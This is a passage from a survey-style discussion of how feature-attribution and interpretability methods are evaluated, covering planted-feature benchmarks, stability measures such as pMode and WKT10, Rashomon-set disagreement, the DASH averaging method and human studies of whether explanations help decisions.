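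### Learning a rule that the researchers wrote

Randomisation checks show whether an explanation depends on the model, but not what a correct explanation would contain. The simulation studies that Murdoch and colleagues recommend are meant to supply that:

1. Write a simple rule and generate a large dataset from it.
2. Train a model on the data until it predicts new cases almost perfectly.
3. Apply the interpretation method and check whether it recovers the rule.

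The argument for these tests is that a model with near-perfect accuracy has probably learned at least part of the rule that generated the data, so an interpretation can be checked against that rule. Murdoch and colleagues cite studies that built particular interactions into the data and tested whether a method could find them in the trained network. They also suggest using earlier experimental findings as a partial check. For example, iterative random forests identified gene interactions in fruit fly embryos with 80% accuracy. Singh and colleagues call a simulation a "weaker form of reality check", and say it works as one only if it captures reality well.

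The weak point is the step from accuracy to the rule. Suppose the researchers generate labels that equal $x_1$, and the data also contain $x_2$, an exact copy of $x_1$. Here are three models that a training run might produce, with their Shapley values at $(1,1)$ for the reference $(0,0)$:

| Model | Accuracy | Correct attribution | Judged by the data's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns $x_1$ | 100% | $(1, 0)$ | Right |
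| Returns $x_2$ | 100% | $(0, 1)$ | Wrong |
| Returns $(x_1 + x_2)/2$ | 100% | $(0.5, 0.5)$ | Partly wrong |

A method that described the second model perfectly would fail the test, while one that always returned $(1, 0)$ without using the model would get full marks. More data would not help, because the copies would agree in every new case too.

This happens with real images. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, re-examined a benchmark that gave photographs of dogs and birds different backgrounds. Its designers found that a model could classify the images from the background alone, and concluded that a correct heatmap should highlight only the background. Zhou and colleagues trained a model on the same images, which was accurate with the background alone, with the animal alone and with both.

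Accuracy becomes informative once the duplicates sometimes disagree. If $x_1$ is equally often 0 and 1, and $x_2$ matches it in a fraction $q$ of cases, a model that uses only $x_2$ has an accuracy of $q$, so a model that does better must make some use of $x_1$. With $q = 0.99$, even 99% accuracy doesn't show which feature the model uses. With $q = 0.5$, the features are independent, and accuracy above 50% shows that the model uses $x_1$.

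Agarwal, Ley and colleagues (2022) remove the duplicates altogether in *OpenXAI*, a collection of datasets, models and scores for testing explanations. Their data generator creates well-separated clusters of cases in which all features vary independently. For each cluster, it randomly picks which features count and how much, then computes the labels from those features. They prove that any accurate model trained on such data will follow the intended rule. But the guarantee depends on excluding correlated features, which fill ordinary tables and easily lead explanations astray. It also covers only the model's behaviour, not its internal computation.

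### Pasting objects into scenes

Another way to close the gap is to check what the trained model needs. Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, created a test called BAM by pasting objects such as dogs and backpacks into photographs of scenes such as bedrooms and bamboo forests. Every one of ten types of object appears in every one of ten types of scene, with 1,000 images per combination. They trained one classifier to name the object and another to name the scene, then measured their accuracy with parts of the image missing:

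| Test images | Object classifier | Scene classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Object in a scene | 91.1% | 94.0% |
| Object on plain grey | 93.1% | 9.8% |
| Scene without the object | 9.7% | 95.5% |

With ten classes, guessing gives 10%. The object classifier therefore depends on the object, while the scene classifier can do without it. Yang and Kim don't claim to know exactly how important the object is to either classifier, only that it matters much more to the object classifier. They test attribution methods in three ways:

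- The model contrast score is the average attribution to the object's pixels in the object classifier minus the same average in the scene classifier. It should be high.
- The input dependence rate concerns only the scene classifier. It is the share of images in which the pasted object gets less attribution than the piece of scene it covers. A random choice of pixels would score about 50%.
- For the input independence rate, they add a dog-like patch and adjust it until it has almost no effect on any of a classifier's outputs. The rate is the share of images in which the attribution to that area changes by less than 10%.

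Grad-CAM did well on all three tests. Plain gradients did well on both rates but had a low contrast score, so the choice of test affects the ranking. Guided Backpropagation's attributions again changed little between classifiers. Most of the other methods gave much more attribution to the ineffective patch in over 80% of images, which would have suggested to a viewer that the dog mattered.

Yang and Kim also trained scene classifiers on data in which a dog appeared in only some types of scene. Zhou and colleagues object that such a model could ignore the dog and rely on the scene alone. But the classifier trained with dogs only in bamboo forests relied partly on the dog. Removing the dogs lowered its accuracy on bamboo forests from 97% to 78%, compared with a drop from 95% to 93% when dogs had appeared in every type of scene during training.

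### Planting a feature the model cannot do without

Zhou and colleagues build a dataset in which only a planted feature can predict the label. They take photographs of two bird species and replace each label with the result of a coin flip, so that nothing about the birds can predict the new labels. They then alter only the images with a positive label, for example by adding a watermark or blurring an area. A model that ignores the alteration has an expected accuracy of 50%. If a model reaches 95%, it must be using the area where the alteration can occur.

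That area matters even in unaltered images, because a model may recognise the negative class by the absence of a watermark. Zhou and colleagues therefore count attributions to the whole area $F$ where an alteration could appear:

$$\text{Attr}\%(F) = \frac{\sum_{i \in F} |s_i|}{\sum_{i=1}^{D} |s_i|}$$

Here $s_i$ is the attribution to pixel $i$ and $D$ is the number of pixels. A good heatmap should score close to 100%, while a random one scores the percentage of the image that the area covers.

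They trained 100 models with five types of alteration, and 70 of the models exceeded 95% accuracy. None of the five methods they tested on these models (gradients, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP) came consistently close to 100%. SHAP did best, averaging 69% when the area covered 40% of the image. The methods often detected the presence of a watermark better than its absence. As training made the models more accurate, and so more dependent on the alteration, only SHAP's attributions to watermarks rose consistently.

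A faithful heatmap may score somewhat below 100%. High accuracy shows what determines the model's choice of class, but a heatmap explains a numerical output, which other pixels can shift without changing the class. This is unlikely to explain why a third of the attribution falls on other pixels in models that are right at least 95% of the time.

Zhou and colleagues ran a similar test on text. They assigned random labels to beer reviews, then changed every article to "the" in reviews labelled positive and to "a" in those labelled negative. The model was over 97% accurate, yet the articles received only 8.6% of its total attention weight, close to their 7.9% share of the words. Models that first select a rationale and then classify from it alone nearly always selected the articles. In a harder version, only the articles in one half of each review matched the label. The rationales then sometimes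 included articles from the other half, which would mislead a reader about what the model had used.

### Using a logistic regression as the answer key

Researchers can also test explanations on a model simple enough to read. Agarwal and colleagues use logistic regression, which adds up weighted features and converts the sum into a probability. They treat the weights, or coefficients, as the correct attribution. Feature agreement is the share of an explanation's top features that are also among the top features by coefficient, and rank agreement requires them to be in the same positions. On data about home-equity loans, the results were:

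| Method | Feature agreement | Rank agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Gradients | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| LIME | 0.910 | 0.682 |
| Gradient × input | 0.205 | 0.029 |
| SHAP | 0.195 | 0.029 |
| Random numbers | 0.149 | 0.046 |

SHAP appears hardly better than chance, largely because the answer key ranks features by their coefficients. The gradient of a logistic regression is its coefficients multiplied by one common factor, so gradients reproduce that ranking automatically. SHAP's attribution in a linear model is instead the coefficient times the feature's distance from the reference, as Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) note in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*. Suppose income has a coefficient of 3 and savings a coefficient of 1. For an applicant with average income and savings two units above average, SHAP gives income 0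 and savings 2. These values correctly describe how the applicant's score came to differ from the average, while the coefficients describe how the score would respond to a change in each feature.

The perfect result for Integrated Gradients has a similar cause. The usual formula ends by multiplying by each feature's distance from the reference. With a reference of zero, that step would rank the features exactly as gradient × input does, so OpenXAI's version probably omits it.

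*Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) raises two further objections. A Rashomon set is a group of different models that fit the data about equally well, and explanations ought to help people tell them apart. The agreement scores can't reward this because they depend only on the order and signs of the coefficients, so an explanation gets the same score whether the coefficients are 0.7 and 0.3 or 0.9 and 0.1. The answer key is also the same for every applicant, which rewards methods that give everyone the same explanation.

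### Benchmarks from 2026

More recent benchmarks take their answer key from the trained model. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, distinguish between the features that determine the labels in the data and the features that influence the model's prediction, and measure only the latter. They build on FunnyBirds, a collection of computer-drawn birds whose parts, such as beaks and wings, can be removed cleanly. The correct importance of part $S_j$ is the change in the model's output when it disappears:

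$$g_j = f(x) - f(x \setminus S_j)$$

They extend this approach to black-and-white images, tables and time series, and report significant limitations in the nine widely used methods they tested. Their answer key describes the model even if it learned the wrong rule, which solves the problem of duplicate features. But the key builds in one definition of importance. It favours $(0,0,0)$ for the OR model and $(1,1,0)$ for the AND model, as infidelity does when researchers remove one feature at a time, so SHAP's $(0.5, 0.5, 0)$ would count as an error in both cases.

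Xie and Al-Moubayed planted changes in text for GPT-2 Small, an early language model, and tested whether attribution methods could pick out the sparse autoencoder items whose activity had changed. A sparse autoencoder rewrites a network's internal activity as a sum of a few items from a large learned list. In one set of sentence pairs, they added a clause expressing sentiment to a neutral sentence. In the other, they deleted the only sentiment word. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the score was 0.792 for additions and 0.520 for deletions. As with the watermarks, the methods were worse at showing that something was missing.

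The planted answer was imperfect, since the model's output moved in the expected direction in only 70% of additions and 77% of deletions. Xie and Al-Moubayed also had to avoid a circular test. If they had used the unedited sentence as SHAP's reference, SHAP's attributions would have been proportional to the changes in activity, so it would have found those changes almost by definition.

### From altered models to ordinary ones

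Ordinary models combine many weak, overlapping cues rather than depending entirely on a watermark, so a method that finds a planted feature may still misdescribe these models. Yang and Kim acknowledge that success on BAM does not guarantee correct attributions for real images, but they argue that the test is useful because a method that fails an easy case will probably fail harder ones.

This is a reasonable presumption, but it doesn't hold for every failure. LIME divides an image into segments before it removes anything, so it may miss a faint alteration that crosses several segments and still do well on whole objects. Rankings also don't always carry over from one test to another. SHAP did best in Zhou and colleagues' image tests but was close to random in OpenXAI's comparison with coefficients.

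Zhou and colleagues moved part of the way towards ordinary models by letting the birds predict the labels again. Each label now kept its original value with probability $r$, so a model could reach an accuracy of at most $r$ from the birds alone. They used Shapley's rule to divide the credit for raising accuracy from 0.5 to 1. If the model gets the planted feature first, that feature earns the whole gain of 0.5. If it gets the birds first, the planted feature still earns at least $1 - r$. The average of the two, as a share of the total gain, is at least

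$$\frac{\tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[0.5 + (1 - r)\bigr]}{0.5} = 1.5 - r$$

The planted feature should therefore receive all the attribution at $r = 0.5$, at least 70% at $r = 0.8$ and at least half at $r = 1$. For watermarks, SHAP's attributions clearly fell as $r$ rose. Those of plain gradients stayed near the expected range only in images that had the watermark. For the other alterations, attributions showed no clear fall as $r$ rose, even with SHAP.

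Zhou and colleagues recommend testing an interpretation method on a model with a known dependence before using it on a model that matters. For example, a hospital that fears its cancer classifier relies on timestamps could first train a similar model that has to use them and check whether the method highlights them. If it doesn't, a heatmap of the real classifier that shows no timestamps should not reassure the hospital. Even if it does, the hospital has tested the method only for timestamps, and the real classifier may still rely on some other artefact that it didn't test.

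## Splitting descriptive accuracy into trueness and stability

Planted features and readable models provide a known answer, but analysts mostly work with ordinary models, some of which predict poorly. Liu and Udell studied how far an analyst can trust a feature ranking from an inaccurate model. They trained the same kind of model many times and compared the rankings.

### Trueness and precision

Liu and Udell borrowed their approach from ISO 5725, an international standard on the accuracy of measurement methods, which divides accuracy into trueness and precision. Trueness is how close the average of many measurements comes to the true value, and precision is how close the measurements come to one another. A rifle with a bent sight puts its shots in a tight cluster away from the bullseye, so it has good precision but poor trueness. A shaky marksman with a straight sight has the opposite problem,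 because the shots scatter evenly around the bullseye.

Liu and Udell treat each ranking of features by importance as one measurement. They define trueness as the probability that a single run returns the true ranking. They interpret precision as stability, which means that the rankings stay similar when the training data are resampled.

This definition of trueness differs from the one in ISO 5725, which considers only the average error. The shaky marksman's errors cancel out on average, but few of the shots hit the bullseye. The probability of an exact hit therefore depends partly on precision, so trueness and precision are no longer separate.

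### How pMode and WKT10 work

Both measures start from bootstrapping, which creates new datasets by drawing examples at random from the original one, with repeats allowed. Liu and Udell train a model on each new dataset and record its ranking.

The first measure, pMode, is the share of runs that return the most common ranking, known as the mode. Full rankings of many features rarely repeat exactly, so only the top three places count. Liu and Udell offer pMode as an upper bound on trueness:

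$$P(r_i = r^*) \le P(r_i = r_{\text{mode}})$$

Here $r_i$ is the ranking from one run, $r^*$ is the true ranking and $r_{\text{mode}}$ is the mode, the most frequent ranking. If the true ranking is the mode, the two sides are equal. Otherwise, the true ranking cannot occur more often than the mode.

Suppose 200 runs return A-B-C 120 times, B-A-C 50 times and A-C-B 30 times, so pMode is 0.6. Trueness is 0.6 if the true ranking is A-B-C and 0.25 if it is B-A-C. If the most important feature is D, trueness is 0.

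WKT10, the measure of stability, is a weighted form of the Kendall tau distance. The unweighted distance is the minimum number of swaps of adjacent features needed to turn one ranking into another, divided by the number of pairs of features. Turning A-B-C into B-A-C takes one swap, and three features form three pairs, so the distance is 1/3. Turning A-B-C into C-B-A takes three swaps, so the distance is 1.

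The plain distance between A-B-C and A-C-B is also 1/3, although these rankings agree on the most important feature. Liu and Udell therefore give any swap that involves place $k$ a penalty of $1/k$. If the penalty depends on the higher of the two places, it is 1 for swapping first and second place and 1/9 for swapping ninth and tenth. They cut each ranking off after tenth place and average the distance over all pairs of runs (19,900 pairs for 200 runs). They then reverse the scale, so that 1 means all the rankings are the same and 0 means they are entirely opposite.

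Focusing on the top-ranked features can change which method looks most stable. *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification* (2026) compares SHAP rankings from models trained with 20 different random seeds, which control the chance choices made during training. Over all 47 features, a linear model was the most stable, with an average rank correlation of 0.917 between seeds, compared with 0.76 to 0.79 for two types of tree ensemble. But most features hardly mattered, and their order in the tree ensembles was largely noise.

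When only the top five features were compared, the tree ensembles were the most stable. Jaccard similarity, the number of features two lists share divided by the number that appear in either, averaged 0.80 and 0.76 for the tree ensembles but 0.38 for a small neural network. Two of the network's top-five lists therefore shared fewer than three features on average.

### Weakening models on 25 datasets

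Liu and Udell ran 200 trials on each of 25 real datasets for yes-or-no classification, covering subjects from healthcare to manufacturing. They set aside 30% of each dataset for testing and trained the models on smaller and smaller parts of the rest to weaken them. They grouped the results by F1 score, which combines the share of positive cases that a classifier finds with the share of its positive predictions that are right.

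The comparison included four types of model. Logistic regression ranks features by the size of their coefficients. A random forest averages decision trees trained independently, while XGBoost builds trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of earlier ones. EBM is a readable additive model similar to the one from the pneumonia study. For the tree models, Liu and Udell tried SHAP, LIME and a traditional score based on how well each feature's splits separate the classes.

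| F1 score | Rankings for the whole model | Rankings for single predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Low (0.5–0.65) | XGBoost with SHAP did best on both measures | XGBoost with SHAP did best |
| Medium (0.65–0.8) | XGBoost with SHAP did best on WKT10, logistic regression slightly better on pMode | EBM beat XGBoost with SHAP on pMode |
| High (0.8–1.0) | Logistic regression did best on both measures | Random forest with SHAP beat XGBoost with SHAP on both measures |

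Both measures rose with model accuracy. SHAP beat the traditional score at explaining whole models and beat LIME at explaining single predictions. Liu and Udell recommend simple methods when all models predict well, and XGBoost with SHAP when none do.

The logistic regression ranking comes straight from the model's coefficients, so it describes the model equally well whether the model predicts well or badly. Yet its scores changed with the amount of training data, and at low accuracy it scored lower than XGBoost with SHAP. The measures must therefore reflect something besides how well an interpretation describes its model.

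The experiment also cannot separate the effect of accuracy from that of sample size, because the least accurate models had the least data. Small samples differ more from one another than large ones, which would make rankings less stable even if accuracy had no influence.

A later study, *Are machine learning interpretations reliable?* (Gan, Zikry and Allen, 2025), kept the amount of data fixed, training models on 70% of the examples in each of 100 random splits per dataset. Within a dataset, the more accurate methods were generally not more stable. Only two datasets showed a significant relationship, and in one of them it came from neural networks that had low accuracy and low stability. Simple models were not reliably more stable either. On one genetic dataset, a random forest with feature importance measured by shuffling each feature's values scored over 0.9 for the overlap between its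 top features in different runs, while all the other methods scored below 0.3.

The two studies are compatible if sample size caused much of the pattern that Liu and Udell found. In that case, collecting more data would make a ranking more stable, but switching to a more accurate method on the same data might not.

### False rankings with perfect scores

An explainer that ignores the model and always lists the features in alphabetical order scores 1 on both measures. Guided Backpropagation showed the same fault in randomisation checks, where its heatmaps barely changed when the network did. Repeated training cannot expose an error that recurs in every run, so a high pMode does not establish trueness.

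A low score can also be misleading. Suppose $x_1$ and $x_2$ are copies of each other, and chance determines which one a model relies on more. Half of the runs return the ranking $x_1, x_2, x_3$ and the other half return $x_2, x_1, x_3$. Even if every ranking is correct for its own model, pMode is 0.5. The plain Kendall distance is 1/3 for the half of the pairs that differ and 0 for the rest, so it averages about 1/6. Subtracting that from 1 gives a stability of about 0.83, so the same rankings look fairly stable by Kendall distance but unstable by pMode.

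The example also violates the upper bound. Each run returns the correct ranking for its model with probability 1, but pMode is only 0.5. Liu and Udell's proof assumes one true ranking $r^*$ for all runs, but each run trains a new model, and these models may have learned different things. Murdoch and colleagues defined descriptive accuracy in terms of what a model has learned. A single $r^*$ can describe only the data, or what this type of model usually learns from them.

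Both measures therefore describe a whole training pipeline, including the data, the type of model, the random choices in training and the explanation method. According to *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, differences between explanations should help people tell similar models apart, but a stability score penalises those differences.

### Why unstable findings still deserve suspicion

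The best defence of stability comes from Yu, whose definition Liu and Udell build on. She and her co-authors on the PDR framework call stability "a prerequisite for trustworthy interpretations" and advise against interpreting any part of a model that changes under appropriate small changes to the data or the model. For example, nobody should interpret the coefficients of a sparse linear model that selects different features after a slight change in the data.

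This advice makes sense when the model is a means of learning about the world. A biologist might use a model to decide which of 50 proteins to study in the laboratory. If a different protein comes first each time the biologist resamples the patients, the top protein in any one ranking is partly an accident of the sample. The ranking may describe its model perfectly and still be a bad reason to spend money on studying that protein. The biologist can therefore reject a finding because it is unstable, but needs more than stability to accept one.

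The defence does not apply when a loan applicant wants to know why a particular model rejected the application. The explanations for retrained models would have been different, but those models did not make the decision.

Even as a filter, stability depends on which changes the researcher tries. In one experiment by Caraker and colleagues, XGBoost with random sampling switched off produced identical feature rankings for all 50 seeds. But when they instead trained each model on a different 80% of the examples, 45 pairs of features had unstable orders.

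*Stable and Faithful Explanations for Knowledge Tracing* (2026), a study of models that track what students have learned, points out two more limits. Its feature rankings agreed across groups of students, but the training data for these groups overlapped, which makes agreement more likely. A stable ranking for the whole model also doesn't show that the explanation for a particular student is stable.

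### Equally good models that rank features differently

Some instability comes from the models and not from the explanation method. Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2021), in *Partial Order in Chaos*, built a small example in which the right answer is partly known. They generated 1,000 cases with four features and computed the target from

$$-8\cos(x_1 - x_2)\cos(x_1 + x_2) + 1.5\,x_3$$

plus a little noise. Exchanging $x_1$ and $x_2$ leaves the formula unchanged, so neither matters more than the other when their values are equal, and $x_4$ does not matter at all. Laberge and colleagues trained five neural networks, all with typical errors between 0.47 and 0.62 on a target whose standard deviation was 4.91. They then computed SHAP values for a case in which all four features had the same value.

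Four networks ranked $x_2$ above $x_1$ in importance, and one ranked $x_1$ above $x_2$. The latter was the second most accurate of the five, so there was no reason to discard it. All five ranked both $x_1$ and $x_2$ above $x_3$, and $x_3$ above $x_4$.

Simple, readable models can disagree in the same way. *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025) compares feature rankings based on the single best small decision tree with rankings based on at least 10,000 nearly optimal ones. On a scale from −1 (opposite rankings) to 1 (identical rankings), agreement was 0.71 for a diabetes dataset but −0.22 for data from a bank. Using the best 100 trees instead of one raised the bank figure to 0.64.

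Some methods therefore report how importance varies over many good models. *The Rashomon Importance Distribution* (2023) also does this over resampled data, so the result is stable under small changes in the sample. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (2024) notes that such methods are used in the hope that some of the good models reflect the process that generated the data.

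### A theorem about correlated features

Caraker and colleagues prove that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete at once when there is such disagreement. Unlike Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem, theirs concerns a ranking used for several models. A ranking is faithful if it never puts feature $k$ above feature $j$ when $\varphi_j(f) > \varphi_k(f)$, where $\varphi_j(f)$ is the importance of feature $j$ in model $f$. It is stable if it is the same for every model that training might produce, and complete if it has no ties.

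The theorem requires two possible models, $f$ and $f'$, that disagree about some pair of features:

$$\varphi_j(f) > \varphi_k(f) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \varphi_k(f') > \varphi_j(f')$$

A complete ranking must put one of the two features first, and a stable ranking keeps that order for both models, so it is unfaithful to one of the models.

This argument assumes only that two such models exist. Caraker and colleagues' larger theory needs further assumptions. While writing it in Lean, a proof-checking program, they found and corrected two contradictions in the original set.

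They also explain why such models exist. Suppose that exchanging the columns of two correlated features makes no statistical difference to the data. Then swapping the two inputs of any model that relies more on $x_1$ gives an equally accurate model that relies more on $x_2$.

Boosted trees tend to exaggerate the difference because each tree learns from the errors that earlier trees left, as *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (2026) describes. If $x_1$ happens to enter first, it accounts for most of the information the two features share, and later trees gain less from $x_2$. Caraker and colleagues calculate that, in an idealised case with correlation $\rho$, the early feature gets $1/(1-\rho^2)$ times the importance of the other. This ratio is 5.3 for a correlation of 0.9, but in their simulations the early feature was used only 1.3 to 2.5 times as often, depending on tree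 depth. Random forests train their trees independently, so the imbalance shrinks as the number of trees grows.

Correlation alone does not make rankings flip. In a dataset on breast tumours, measurements of a tumour's perimeter and area have a correlation of 0.98 and nearly equal importance. Their order had a flip rate of 48% across 50 XGBoost models, close to the 50% expected by chance. In data from the lender Lending Club, age and length of credit history have a correlation of 0.86, but age contributed about three times as much and the order was stable. Caraker and colleagues often state their result as if it applied to all correlated features, but it applies only when possible models disagree about the order.

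### How often rankings flip

To estimate how common the problem is, Caraker and colleagues trained 20 XGBoost models with different seeds on each of 77 public datasets and looked at every pair of features with an absolute correlation above 0.5. They counted a dataset as unstable if at least one such pair appeared in its less common order in more than 10% of the models (at least three of the 20). Of the 77 datasets, 52 (68%) were unstable. The share was 35% for datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93% for the rest.

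The paper's introduction presents the 68% as the share of datasets in which the most important feature changes, but the survey counted flips between any two correlated features, even if both were near the bottom of the ranking.

Caraker and colleagues consider 68% a lower bound, because 20 models are too few to detect many of the pairs that flip in slightly more than 10% of models. But the rule can also fail datasets that should pass. They calculate that a pair with a true flip rate of only 5% has a 7.5% chance of exceeding the 10% limit by luck. If a dataset has 20 such pairs and their results are independent, the chance that at least one exceeds the limit is $1 - 0.925^{20}$, or 79%. The true share could be higher or lower than 68%. Datasets with many features also have more pairs, and so more chances to fail.

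Even so, the consequences for individuals can be considerable. Caraker and colleagues simulated 10,000 loan applications with five correlated income features and trained 25 models. For 43% of the 6,602 rejected applicants, the main reason given for rejection would have depended on which model the lender used.

### Averaging over models and reporting ties

Caraker and colleagues' remedy gives up completeness. Their method, DASH (Diversified Aggregation of SHAP), works as follows:

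1. Train at least 25 models with different seeds and compute each feature's average absolute SHAP value in each model.
2. Average these values over the models.
3. For each pair of features, divide the average difference in importance by its standard error. If the result $Z$ lies between −1.96 and 1.96, report a tie.

For $M$ models, with $\bar\Delta_{jk}$ the average difference and $\hat\sigma_{jk}$ its standard deviation across models, the test is

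$$Z_{jk} = \frac{\bar\Delta_{jk}}{\hat\sigma_{jk}/\sqrt{M}}$$

For tumour perimeter and area, the average difference is about 0.15 standard deviations. With 25 models, $Z$ is about 0.15 × √25 = 0.75, so DASH would report a tie. With 200 models, $Z$ would be about 2.1, and DASH would rank perimeter above area. A tie therefore means only that the models trained so far are not enough to rank the two features, which may still differ in importance.

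Averaging also stabilises this pair slowly. The flip rate was 45% for single models and still 30% for averages of 25. Caraker and colleagues report that it fell to zero for averages of 50, but they had only 50 models, so every average of 50 probably used the same models. By their formula, reducing the flip rate to 5% would require averaging about 120 models.

The test in the third step is essential because an average alone nearly always produces an order. In Laberge and colleagues' example, averaging the five networks gave 4.65 for $x_2$ and 3.90 for $x_1$, a difference that the formula behind the data does not support. Laberge and colleagues keep only the comparisons on which all sufficiently accurate models agree. This yields a partial order in which $x_1$ and $x_2$ both rank above $x_3$, $x_3$ ranks above $x_4$, and $x_1$ and $x_2$ are not ordered relative to each other. The rule is more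 cautious than DASH, since a single disagreeing model removes a comparison. The result also depends on how accurate a model must be to be included.

Ties restore consistency only if faithfulness means never contradicting a model, as defined above. Caraker and colleagues formally define faithfulness more strictly, requiring a ranking to put $j$ above $k$ whenever the model does. A tie fails that requirement for both $f$ and $f'$, so under the strict definition no stable ranking, complete or not, can be faithful to both.

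A tie discards the order that a particular model uses. For a group of $m$ interchangeable features, this loses $\log_2(m!)$ bits, which is 1 bit for a pair and 6.9 bits for a group of five. Caraker and colleagues argue that little of value is lost, because retraining would have changed this order anyway. A biologist studying proteins can accept that argument, but an auditor may not be able to.

Suppose that half of a bank's possible models return $x_1$, a permitted feature, and the other half return $x_2$, a forbidden feature that always equals $x_1$. The bank uses a model that returns $x_2$. The average attribution over the possible models is $(0.5, 0.5)$, but the correct attribution for the bank's model is $(0, 1)$. Caraker and colleagues call audits based on one model's SHAP values unreliable because the verdict may change with the seed. In this example, the verdict changes because the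 models differ, and the auditor needs to know which one the bank is using. For debugging a model in use, however, they recommend reporting its own SHAP values with a warning about instability.

A stable average can also be wrong about the data. Paillard, Reyero Lobo and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations*, studied importance scores based on prediction error, such as the increase in error when researchers retrain a model without a feature. They treated the best possible predictor's scores as the truth. Averaging the scores of many imperfect models reduces random variation but leaves the bias from each model's poor fit. Averaging therefore improves precision without improving trueness, in the terms of ISO 5725.

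Paillard and colleagues therefore average the models' predictions and explain the combined model, which usually fits better. For squared error, and apart from sampling error, they show that combining $B$ models whose outputs have correlation $\rho$ multiplies the error in this score by

$$\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{B}$$

With ten models and a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 0.55, so the error falls by almost half. In health data on 46,382 people, a combination of ten models that predicted body mass index from blood proteins explained 62% of the variation, compared with an average of 54% for the individual models. The benefit largely disappears for importance scores that apply the same model to original and altered inputs.

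The bank could also make its decisions with the average of the models. If half of the models return $x_1$ and half return $x_2$, the average is $(x_1 + x_2)/2$, and its correct attribution is $(0.5, 0.5)$. The tie would then describe the model that makes the decisions, and the auditor would see that this model uses the forbidden feature.

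## Whether automatic scores predict usefulness to people

A feature ranking can be faithful to its model and stable under retraining but still not help the person who reads it. Doshi-Velez and Kim accepted the use of formulas mainly when someone had already validated them with people. Several groups have since run experiments relevant to this condition.

### Size, reading time and decisions

Doshi-Velez and Kim ran one of these experiments with five colleagues and reported it in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019). They wrote sets of if-then rules by hand and told participants that a machine had learned them from the food preferences or illnesses of aliens. They chose aliens so that nobody could draw on prior knowledge. Participants used the rules to work out a recommendation, to check one, or to decide whether changing the input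 would affect a recommendation's correctness. The researchers recruited 900 people online and analysed the answers of 367. Most of the others had failed the practice questions.

Larger rule sets slowed people down, by an amount that depended on what made them larger. Each extra line added about one second to the response time, an effect that was statistically significant in only one of the two settings. Each newly defined concept added about six seconds. People were 8 to 13 seconds faster when the rules spelled out a concept's conditions in place than when they named the concept and defined it separately. Repeating the same terms made little difference. A score that only counts lines would therefore leave out most of what makes a rule set slow to read.

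None of these variations had a significant effect on accuracy. The instructions put accuracy before speed, so Lage and colleagues think any difficulty made people slower instead. Their results support using size, especially the number of new concepts, as a proxy for reading effort. They aren't evidence about descriptive accuracy, because the rules were correct by construction.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, studied size in a more realistic decision. Across four experiments, 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model. The model had either two features or eight, and some people saw its weights while others saw only its prediction. For ordinary apartments, everyone saw the same rounded predictions, so only the presentation differed.

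People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were best at guessing what the model would predict. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw an eight-feature model with hidden weights. On average, everyone would have done better by copying the model.

The model greatly overpriced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms because it added $350,000 per bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms. People who could see that weight corrected the error less than people who could not. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected information overload, so in the last experiment they showed some participants a note pointing out the apartment's odd layout. Among those participants, the difference essentially disappeared.

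A linear model's weights describe it exactly, so explanations that showed the weights had perfect descriptive accuracy. They helped people predict the model's output but not decide when to trust it.

### When a simplified task with people misleads

Guessing a model's output is the standard task in human-grounded evaluation. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) compared that task with a real decision. Participants saw photographs of meals, and a simulated AI, set up to be wrong a quarter of the time, judged whether the fat content exceeded some percentage. The explanation was either four similar meals or a list of the ingredients the AI had recognised.

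In the simplified task, 183 people predicted the AI's answer. In the real task, 102 others judged the fat content themselves, and 65 of them received both recommendations and explanations:

| | Similar meals | List of ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| Simplified task: correct predictions of the AI | 64% | 64% |
| Simplified task: share who preferred this explanation | 62% | 38% |
| Real task: correct decisions when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
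| Real task: correct decisions when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |
| Real task: share who preferred this explanation | 37% | 63% |

Results from the simplified task did not indicate that seeing similar meals would help people catch the AI's errors. Preferences also reversed between the two tasks, and in the real task people preferred the explanation with which they caught fewer errors. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results. They suggest that people have to study an AI's explanations to predict what it will do, but can skip them when making a decision.

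This experiment compared two kinds of human study and did not test any formulas. It matters for formulas because researchers will usually validate them with the cheaper kind of study, in which people guess a model's output. A formula that predicts how well people guess may not predict how well they make decisions.

### Comparing formulas with people's opinions

*Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (Liedeker, Ell and colleagues, 2026) compared automatic scores with people's ratings. A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the model's output, for example that the model would have classed a mushroom as edible if it had not smelled fishy. The researchers generated 85 such explanations from datasets on mushrooms, obesity and heart disease. They scored each with seven common metrics, including the number of changed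 features, the size of the changes and the distance from real cases. Then 167 people rated the explanations on five questions, such as whether they were understandable, plausible and satisfying.

Across all 85 explanations, only one metric, the trust score, correlated significantly with the average rating. It compares the changed input's distance from real cases of its new class with its distance from other classes. Its correlation was 0.31, so it accounted for about 9% of the variation in ratings. Some correlations were stronger within single datasets, but they were contradictory. For example, one metric measures how unrelated the changed features are, and it correlated negatively with satisfaction for mushrooms and positively for obesity.

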